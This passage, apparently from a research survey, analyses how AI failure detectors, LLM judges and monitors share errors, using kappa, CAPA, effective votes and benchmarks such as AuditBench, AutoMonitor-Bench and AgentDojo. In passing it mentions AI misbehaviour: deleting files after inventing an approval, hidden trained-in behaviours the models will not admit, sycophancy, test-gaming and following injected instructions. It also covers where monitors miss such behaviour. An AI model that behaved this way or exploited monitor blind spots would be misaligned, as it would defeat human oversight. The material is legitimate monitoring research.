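Agreement is still useful, particularly for checking reference labels. Suppose two people label the same transcripts using the same instructions and disagree on a third of the transcripts. At least one person is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least one in six. Recall measured against these labels would mean very little. The evaluator can find this problem without knowing any correct answers, and can rewrite the instructions before scoring any detectors.

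Every disagreement between two detectors is an error by one of them, but they can also agree and both be wrong. A and B make 2,090 errors between them, counting misses and false alarms. So do A and C, because B and C have the same recall and the same number of false alarms. A and B disagree on 2,068 records, which accounts for nearly all of their errors, while A and C disagree on 210, which accounts for about a tenth of theirs. C looks more reliable than B only because it makes most of its errors on the same records as A.

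*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) makes a stronger case for kappa. It acknowledges that kappa depends heavily on prevalence, but concludes that kappa can sometimes indicate validity as well as repeatability. Validity here has a narrow epidemiological meaning, which is whether classification errors bias an odds ratio (a measure of how strongly two things, such as smoking and a disease, are associated). The conclusion doesn't extend to the number of failures that a set of detectors misses.

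Agreement can also help show whether two detectors respond to the same thing. If a developer builds two probes to detect deception and they rarely flag the same records, at least one of them may be detecting something else, or they may be detecting different kinds of deception. High agreement would be evidence that they detect the same thing, though it might not be deception. A and C evidently respond to something in common, but 95% of the records they both flag are harmless.

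Another use is to confirm an alarm. As the AND rule showed, this works well for A and B and badly for A and C. The contrast comes from what each partner does with the records that A has already flagged:

| Partner | Share of A's 60 catches it also flags | Share of A's 1,000 false alarms it also flags | Share of doubly flagged records that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 33% | 0.1% | 95% |
| C | 83% | 90% | 5.3% |

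A flag from B is strong evidence of a failure because B is 333 times more likely to flag A's catches than A's false alarms. C is slightly less likely to flag a catch than a false alarm, so its agreement with A lowers the probability that a record is a failure from 5.7% to 5.3%. Records that A flags and C passes are more likely to be failures, at 10 out of 110 (9.1%).

So a second flag is good confirmation only if the two detectors seldom share false alarms. Their kappa doesn't show how often they do, but a reviewer can find out by reading a sample of the records that both flagged. Even when shared false alarms are rare, as with A and B, a second flag is better for deciding which records to read first than which to discard, because most of the failures the pair catches have only one flag.

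### Two readings of low agreement

A detector may disagree with A because it catches failures that A misses, or because it is noisy. In its guidance, the FDA describes the same ambiguity in diagnostic testing, where a new test will agree poorly with an older one if it is better, and may also do so if it is worse. The FDA says there is "no statistical solution" for determining which is the case from the comparison alone.

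Compare B with a useless detector that flags 1,050 records at random:

| | B | Random detector (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with A | 99.793% | 99.789% |
| Kappa with A | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Records flagged in common with A | 21 | 1.1 |
| Unique catches beside A | 30 | 0.04 |

Raw agreement and kappa give little indication that one of these detectors would raise coverage from 60% to 90% and the other would leave it unchanged. The 21 shared flags show that B isn't flagging at random, since chance would produce about one. But even a large excess over chance could come from shared false alarms, as it mostly does for C, and it doesn't measure what B finds on its own.

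B differs from the random detector in its unique catches, which somebody has to confirm by reading the records. This needn't take long, because 30 of the 1,029 records that only B flagged are failures. A random sample of 100 would contain about three failures, and would contain none only about one time in 20. A sample of 100 from the random detector's flags would almost certainly contain no failures. But if B catches a kind of failure that the reviewer doesn't know about, the reviewer will mistake those catches for false alarms. Taking A's verdicts as the truth would be worse, since every unique catch by B would then count as a false alarm.

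### Measuring shared errors instead of shared verdicts

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two language models are by how much their mistakes overlap, and treats high similarity as a risk. Its measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the same form as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

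It builds on an earlier measure called error consistency, which marks each model right or wrong on every question and counts how often both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the models' accuracies. If their errors were independent, two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy would match on half. Without the correction, accurate models would seem similar simply because they are accurate.

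Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as a match, while CAPA counts different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 60 questions, both are wrong on 20, and each is right alone on 10. Their error consistency is 0.52 whatever wrong answers they give. If each model gives a single answer rather than probabilities, CAPA is 0.58 when they always choose the same wrong option and 0.17 when they never do. In the first case the models seem to share misconceptions, while in the second the same questions are merely hard for both.

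CAPA also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, but comparing only their top choices would count them as disagreeing. For each question, CAPA calculates the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, CAPA takes the average probability that each model gives to the right answer and spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong ones.

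Much of this refinement disappears for detectors, because a verdict to flag or pass can be wrong in only one way. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two choices and no probabilities are used. In the running example, CAPA is 0.01 for A and B and 0.90 for A and C, almost the same as kappa. False alarms dominate it for the same reason they dominate kappa, so it must be calculated on the failures alone to give information about coverage. On the failures, it equals kappa exactly, at −0.4 for A and B and 0.8 for A and C.

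The more useful change is that evaluators can read a CAPA of 0.90 as a warning that two models make the same mistakes, whereas people often take a kappa of 0.90 as reassurance. They can read it this way because CAPA uses the right answers to correct for the models' accuracy. Evaluators therefore need reference labels to compute CAPA, which they don't need for kappa.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but when they controlled for accuracy, every judge's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge's high marks may therefore partly reflect mistakes it shares with the model it grades. The similarity scores came from multiple-choice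 questions, so the result may not apply to judges reading long transcripts of an AI system at work.

CAPA extends to larger groups by averaging over pairs, so it has the same limitation that Chen's examples showed for pairwise correlations. On the failures in those examples, CAPA would be zero whether the set's coverage was 75% or 100%.

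## How often AI models and judges are wrong together

To measure how often several systems fail together, researchers give them the same tasks, check their answers against known correct ones, and count the tasks that more than one system gets wrong. They have recently done this with dozens of language models, mostly by having them answer questions or grade other models' answers. The models share far more errors than they would if they erred independently, even when they come from different companies.

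### From student programmers to coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the 27 programs mentioned earlier failed independently. Students at two universities wrote the programs, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs, and the experimenters compared every output with that of a trusted 28th version. The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

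Programs that contained the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Two programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and the other 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

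*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for most of the expected 115. Within each programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected.

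Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, including 87 pairs whose two programs came from different agents. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had already concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated faults, and changing the agent or the language seems to be such a difference. Voting still helped, since groups of three programs that used the majority answer failed an average of 131 times, compared with 387 for single programs.

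### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen gave mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that every model attempted (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%).

Chen compared this with the prediction of the single-factor copula mentioned earlier, which works like this:

1. For each pair of models, count the questions that both got wrong.
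2. Imagine that each model has a hidden score on every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a cut-off. Find how strongly the two models' hidden scores must be correlated to produce the number of shared errors in step 1. The average over all pairs was 0.78.
3. Assume that a single shared influence, such as the difficulty of the question, causes all of this correlation. Calculate how often all 67 hidden scores would fall below their cut-offs at once.

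Using the average correlation between pairs of models, the predicted share of questions that all the models get wrong is 2.1%, or about seven out of 330. The models were all wrong on about 2.5 times as many, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. Giving each pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. As expected, the shortfall grew steadily as Chen drew larger random groups of models.

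The second step is easy to get wrong by treating the ordinary correlation between the models' right and wrong marks, which is 0.53, as the correlation between hidden scores. That gives a prediction of only 0.16%, which makes the observed rate seem to be 32 times the prediction. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and warns others about it.

The results from other benchmarks rest on even fewer joint errors:

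| Benchmark | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Share, with 95% interval | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 0 | below 3% | – |

The models' errors were less correlated in pairs on MATH-Hard, which lowered the prediction and raised the ratio to 8.3. At the same pairwise correlation as MATH-500, the ratio would be 3.3, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the models failed together more often on MATH-Hard. There were also so few joint errors that a few wrong answer keys or misread answers could change the ratio. This is a real risk, because Chen had to regrade everything after finding that an earlier answer-reading program had misjudged one model's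 accuracy by 26 percentage points.

The absence of joint errors on GPQA-Diamond seems to come from the multiple-choice format. When many models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. Every model then got the same 10 questions wrong (12.7%), although at least one model had answered each of them correctly when the options were present.

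### What a panel of judges is worth

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same work and take the majority verdict, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Mistakes cancel less when they are more correlated, and researchers often express this correlation as an effective number of votes.

The formula comes from comparing variances. Mark each of n judges 1 on an item if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that every judge's marks have the same variance, v, and that every pair has the same error correlation, r. Adding up the n marks gives a total whose variance is the sum of n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average mark:

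variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, using the mean correlation over all pairs of models for r. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the formula levels off at 1/r, about 2.6.

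Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on about 0.04 items in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

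Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, with a correlation of 0.60.

Part of the correlation may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and when people are almost evenly split, nine judges who choose the less popular label are not necessarily wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

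Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat less correlation among ten judges, which were five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges picked the better response in 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers. Their mean error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth 3.51 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges with the same prompt style or from the same model family would share more errors. Prompt style made no difference. Judges from the same family shared fewer errors than judges from different families on RewardBench, but more on a second dataset. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second one increased the panel's worth by only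 0.11 votes.

More accurate judges shared a larger proportion of their errors. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but its error correlation was 0.56 and it was worth only 1.41 independent votes. These models would still be wrong together less often than the open-weight models, because they make far fewer errors. Putting the average error rates and correlations into the formula for two judges shows that two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with about 16% for two of the open-weight models given the same type of prompt.

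A panel can also be useful when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) to check labels on product descriptions from an online shop. The judges were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority verdict was more accurate than any single judge. Panels of three were more accurate with three models and one prompt each (91.8%) than with one model and three prompts (89.9%). The test somewhat favours the panel, because experts decided only the 1,416 labels that the panel disputed. The other 11,310 counted as correct because the panel agreed with them, although an expert who checked 400 of these overturned only 12.

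### Effective votes and combined coverage

The formula for effective votes matches only the variance of an average, and joint errors depend on more than that, so the coverage of a panel with 2.18 effective votes can differ from that of two independent judges. If Kohli's panel had behaved like 2.18 independent judges with its average error rate, all of them would have been wrong on 8.6% of items, but the actual figure was 5.1%.

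The effective number of votes can also understate the joint-miss rate, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the detectors in a larger set miss the same failure. In the earlier example, where a common cause hides 10% of failures from every detector, ten detectors have a pairwise correlation of 0.13 and are worth 4.6 independent votes. That many independent detectors would jointly miss 2.8% of failures, but these ten jointly miss 10%.

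The formula works better for a pair, provided that the correlation is calculated from the failures alone. A and B then count as 3.4 independent votes, which is more than two because their misses are negatively correlated, and A and C count as 1.1. When the correlation is calculated over all million records, the figures are 1.98 and 1.05, but these mostly reflect false alarms, as kappa does.

A panel's number of effective votes can rise while its decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues showed this by changing the reference labels on some pairs so that the judges most influenced by the order of the two responses would fail together. Changing 20% of the labels raised the panel's apparent number of effective votes from 3.4 to 6.0, because concentrating errors in one group lowered the average correlation across the whole panel. But only 79% of the panel's strongest majority decisions were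 correct, compared with 90% when 5% of the labels were changed.

### A right answer that nobody can pick out

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. So on about 14% of the questions, at least one model was right but the vote was wrong.

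Fifteen models guessing independently would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, slightly more than the 98.4% for the real models. Individually, the real models were far more accurate on legal questions than guessing, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the five questions that every model missed were poor tests. One depended on a document that the models did not have, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous.

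In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the same tendency in more than 350 models. According to Kohli, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks, a figure that Chen says covers cases where both models are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Chen adds that errors were more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same provider.

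But the statistic doesn't show how often both models are wrong. It would be useless for detectors, since two detectors that both miss a failure always give the same wrong verdict.

The gap between having a right answer somewhere in the set and being able to use it appears in several of these experiments:

| Test | Models | At least one right | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
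| Colombian law | 15 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 94.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MATH-500 (Chen) | 67 | 94.8% | 83.6% | – |
| Competitive programming (Chen) | 18 | 92.1% | 82.5% | – |

Chen tried to close the gap by choosing a model for each question. On a mixed set of benchmarks where the best single model scored 90.1%, a trained selector scored 90.6%, and more elaborate selectors did worse. Chen also asked a language model to choose, using a description of each model's strengths, and it sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which model will be right when the good ones disagree.

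This problem affects alarms less because somebody can check them. If B is the only detector to flag a failure, a reviewer can confirm it without a majority by opening the record and seeing that the AI system invented an approval before deleting files. If the flag is wrong, the reviewer loses some time. A person who doesn't know Colombian law can't check 15 conflicting answers this way, because finding the right one would mean researching the question from scratch.

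Some answers can also be easy to check. On Chen's programming benchmark, a developer with good enough tests could run the programs from all 18 models and keep one that passed for each problem. That would solve 92.1% of the problems, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. With weaker tests, some wrong programs would pass and the developer would gain less.

Checking flags helps much less if the reviewer is another language model with blind spots similar to the detectors', because a failure is then caught only if a detector flags it and the reviewer confirms the flag. Judges' errors are correlated, which is a good reason to test such a reviewer on known failures before letting it dismiss flags.

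### From common errors to rare failures

The judges in these panels were often wrong on a third of the items, while the failures that detectors look for may occur once in 10,000 records. This difference matters less than it seems, because coverage depends only on the failures, and a detector may well miss 40% or 50% of them.

A bigger difference is that the judges' error counts mix mistakes of every kind, which for a detector would be like adding misses to false alarms. Kohli's results include separate figures for each correct label. The panel was worth 2.40 votes on pairs where neither relation held, but only 1.85 on contradictions, which made up 16.5% of the items. This shows that an overall correlation can understate the correlation in the category that matters, though it doesn't establish that judges generally share more errors on rare categories.

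Rarity also limits how precisely joint misses can be measured. Chen needed 330 questions to observe 17 joint errors. If an evaluator tested A and B on 100 known failures and found 10 joint misses, the 95% interval for the joint-miss rate would be about 5% to 18%. Combined coverage could then be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Adding harmless records to the test would not narrow this interval.

The panels also consisted entirely of language models reading the same text. A mix of detectors that includes probes, fixed rules and people might share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the first set of sentence pairs would be worth 5.8 votes, more than twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours people, because the label most people chose was counted as correct.

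A low correlation can also be misleading when two judges have very different error rates. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, compared with 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers. But the open-weight judges made about three times as many errors. At the average error rates, an open-weight judge would repeat about 43% of a frontier judge's errors, and a second frontier judge would repeat about 48%, so the open-weight judge is only slightly better at catching the first judge's errors.

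Ghanem (2026) notes that nobody has directly measured whether related models fail together when they write, defend and test software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring whether a checker shares the weaknesses of the model it checks by dividing the checker's miss rate on that model's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If a monitor misses 30% of a model's real failures and 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and a test that used only planted failures would overstate the monitor's recall.

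## What a second detector adds on known failures

Most of the models in the previous section answered questions or graded answers. To measure what detector B adds to detector A, an evaluator can collect known failures or plant new ones, then run both detectors on all of them. Because the evaluator knows where every failure is, they can easily count the ones both detectors miss.

A complete result would give each detector's recall, the pair's combined coverage, and the unique catches and false alarms that the second detector adds, as the running example does for A and B. Several of the experiments below leave out the overlap between detectors because they were designed to rank detectors or tune a single system.

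### Bug finders on real bugs

Software engineers have long tested static bug finders, which look for mistakes in code without running it, on bugs that developers had already found and fixed. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes Habib and Pradel's test of three such tools, Infer, ErrorProne and SpotBugs, on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) gives their 2018 result as a combined coverage of 4.5%, the share of bugs that at least one tool found.

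No single tool can have found more than 4.5% of the bugs, so adding the other two raised the share found by a few percentage points at most. Detectors this weak will rarely find the same bugs, even if they aren't complementary. Two independent tools that each found 3% of bugs would have only about one bug in 1,100 in common. A small overlap is therefore a sign that detectors are complementary only when their recalls are high enough to make a larger overlap likely otherwise.

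*How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* also tested SpotBugs alone on bugs confined to a single statement. SpotBugs found about 12% of them, counting any warning on the right line as a catch. For this result, the researchers set it to report even its lowest-confidence warnings, and it produced more than 200 million warnings.

### Extra verdicts from one model

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety classifier that gives several verdicts on a prompt at once. One labels the prompt safe or unsafe, another identifies any of 14 types of harm, and a third identifies any of 11 jailbreak strategies. The researchers combined these with the OR rule, so a prompt counts as unsafe if the classifier labels it unsafe or identifies any harm or jailbreak strategy. Combined coverage works the same way here as it does for detectors of AI failures, although this classifier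 detects harmful requests.

| Verdicts combined | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm type | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

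These are F1 scores, although the paper's text calls two of them recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can fall while recall rises. That must have happened on OpenAI Moderation, where using all three verdicts lowered F1 by 6.1 points. Adding verdicts under the OR rule can't remove a correct detection, so the whole drop comes from added false alarms.

On clearly harmful prompts, the extra verdicts raised recall by more than they raised F1. If a benchmark contains only harmful prompts, false alarms are impossible and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). The SimpleSafetyTests F1 scores of 93.4 and 98.7 would then correspond to recalls of about 88% and 97%. The paper doesn't give each verdict's recall, the unique catches or the number of false alarms.

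Zaratiana and colleagues chose to combine the safety and harm-type verdicts because that combination had the best average on the same benchmarks they report. The 0.7-point gain is small enough that a different mix of benchmarks could reverse it. When they judged responses instead of prompts, adding the harm-type verdict raised the HarmBench score by 2.1 points, slightly lowered the scores on three other benchmarks and left the average at 82.7.

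The three verdicts also share too much to count as separate detectors. They come from the same encoder (the part of the model that reads the text) and the same small scoring network, and their training labels are linked. A language model assigned harm types and jailbreak strategies only to examples already labelled unsafe, and every safe example counted as benign by default. If some kind of harmful prompt was originally mislabelled as safe, the model would be trained to make the same mistake in all three verdicts.

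Some of the false alarms may be errors in the reference labels. One benchmark prompt labeled safe is "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" Flagging it counts as a false alarm, even though the decision is reasonable.

### Probes and language models

A probe and a language model have less in common than three verdicts from one classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares the two on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reads the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the language-model detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself with a prompt asking it to classify the request. These are the miss rates of Flash and of the probe that the researchers selected for further tests, with two calculated columns for the pair:

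| Attack requests | Missed by Flash | Missed by probe | Most that both could miss | Missed by both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 8.8% |

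The probe is better at detecting known jailbreaks and Flash is better at detecting attacks rewritten as stories, so they seem worth combining. The main results don't show how many requests both detectors missed, so their combined coverage of the rewritten attacks under the OR rule could be anywhere from 79% to 100%. The experiments with language models in the previous section are a reason to expect more joint misses than there would be if the detectors' misses were independent.

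The combined false alarm rate is also a range. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of short, ordinary requests and the probe 0.7%, so flagging whatever either one flags would produce false alarms on between 0.7% and 1.0%, or 7,000 to 10,000 per million such requests. On harmless requests about cybersecurity, which are easier to mistake for attacks, the rate would be between 14% and 21%.

The researchers combined the two detectors in a cascade, in which the language model reads only the requests the probe is least sure about. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, and one version of the cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings.

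This result doesn't establish that the cascade catches more attacks. According to the paper's introduction, the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the graph cited there shows a weighted error that includes false alarms. In that error, a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a percentage point of misses. A cascade could therefore lower the error by raising fewer false alarms, without catching any new attacks.

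Some pairs of probes in the same results would catch few attacks of one kind even when used together. One linear probe and one attention probe, which learns which parts of the prompt to weigh most heavily, were trained only on shorter prompts. On attacks in very long prompts, the linear probe missed 99.1% and the attention probe missed 87.9%, so at least 87% of the attacks must have got past both. An attention probe that was also trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, so the training data mattered far more here than adding another probe would have.

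### Monitors that err in opposite directions

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each matched with a harmless response to the same task. The examples included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to satisfy a test without doing the task. Across most of the monitors, lower miss rates went with higher false-alarm rates. Open-source models tended to miss more than proprietary ones. The results include many candidates for anyone who wants to pair a monitor that misses too much with one that flags too much.

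Two monitors can err in opposite directions and still add nothing to each other. Suppose a developer loosens A's threshold until it catches 75 failures and raises 20,000 false alarms. The original A misses more failures and the loosened A raises more false alarms, but the loosened A flags everything the original does. The pair therefore performs exactly like the loosened A under the OR rule and exactly like the original under the AND rule. Each monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough to distinguish this pair from a useful one. Because every monitor read the same samples, an evaluator could distinguish them by counting the failures caught only by the monitor that flags less.

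In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, had a strong tendency to flag too much. The researchers added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and asked the monitors to flag reasoning that showed misbehaviour, such as following the hint. The monitors missed few cases of hint-following, but the measure of over-flagging reached 54.7% for one of the monitored models.

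The escape measure is the share of outputs that the monitor passed multiplied by the share of answers that switched to the hinted option. The over-flagging measure is the share of outputs flagged multiplied by the share of answers that stayed the same. These are not ordinary miss and false-alarm rates. About 20% to 27% of answers switched, depending on the model, so a monitor that flagged nothing would have an escape measure of only about 20% to 27%, although it missed every case. If the flag rate covers all outputs together, as its definition suggests, a monitor flagging at random would get the same two scores as a good one that flagged equally often. The measures suggest that this monitor flags a great deal, but they are poor evidence about which second detector would catch what it misses.

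### Finding behaviours planted in models

Developers also look for failures by auditing a model directly, before anyone uses it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of auditing on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The agent had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

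The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best addition was a tool that had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Petri, an automated auditor, had already held conversations with the model from 106 starting instructions. Adding those transcripts to ordinary chat lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%.

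Petri still found one of the behaviours far more often. The agent identified sycophantic deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and in 17 of 64 without them. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the counts were 37 with the transcripts and 60 without. Those counts are enough for a rough comparison between repeating one method and using both:

| Runs | Miss deference to users | Miss animal welfare | Average |
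|---|---|---|---|
| One with chat alone | 73% | 6% | 40% |
| One with Petri's transcripts | 36% | 42% | 39% |
| Two with chat alone | 54% | 0.4% | 27.2% |
| Two with Petri's transcripts | 13% | 18% | 15.4% |
| One of each | 26% | 3% | 14.5% |

The last three rows multiply the miss rates for each behaviour, as Littlewood and colleagues did for their railway faults. One run with each tool is far better than two with chat alone, but only slightly better than two with Petri's transcripts. The calculation doesn't account for differences between the four models that share each behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also picked out these two behaviours because the contrast was large. Their main results compare individual tools and don't give the combined coverage of any pair.

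Giving an agent another tool also differs from adding a detector under the OR rule, because the agent can then miss failures it would have caught without the tool. The agent with Petri's transcripts could still chat with the model, yet it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 23 fewer runs than the agent without them. Another tool, which altered the model's activations to try to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. An agent can only do a limited amount of work and can follow the wrong lead. To keep everything that either agent catches, a developer would have to run them separately and check the guesses from both.

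The success rates don't reflect the work of checking every guess. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts the same as a run with ten variations on the right answer. Pooling two runs gives a developer up to 20 guesses to investigate, and on a model with no hidden behaviour every guess would be wrong.

### The false alarms that balanced tests hide

AutoMonitor-Bench has as many harmless samples as failures, which makes both error rates easy to estimate but gives no sense of how many flags a reviewer would face. Here is how three detectors would score with equal numbers of each, and at the running example's prevalence of 0.01%:

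| Detector | Precision, equal numbers | F1, equal numbers | Precision at 0.01% | F1 at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 75% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| A or B | 99.8% | 95% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Recall of 90%, false-alarm rate of 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.2% |

Adding B raises F1 from 75% to 95% on the balanced test with no visible change in precision, but it lowers both when only 0.01% of records are failures. This happens even though the detectors are unchanged, because B adds 999 false alarms in a million records and only one or two in a benchmark with 1,505 harmless samples.

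The third detector would have the second-highest F1 of the three on a balanced test, but in real use it would raise about 100,000 false alarms while catching 90 failures.

A common alternative to F1 is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless record, but it has a similar weakness. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combined a model's activations with the text available to an outside observer. Their AUROC was 0.957 on a benchmark for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 on one for predicting refusals. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to find.

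AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in tool results. On this test, a monitor using only activations had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but the result shows that a monitor can rank cases well without being usable as an alarm.

Gao also shows how quickly false alarms build up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks.

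Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless records. Gao calculates that an evaluator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the rate below 5%. The same formula gives about 3,000 for the 0.1% rate of A and B. A monitor could raise no false alarms on any of the 1,505 harmless samples in AutoMonitor-Bench and still have a rate of about 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. Harmless samples are easier to collect than failures, so a test can include many more of them, preferably from ordinary use.

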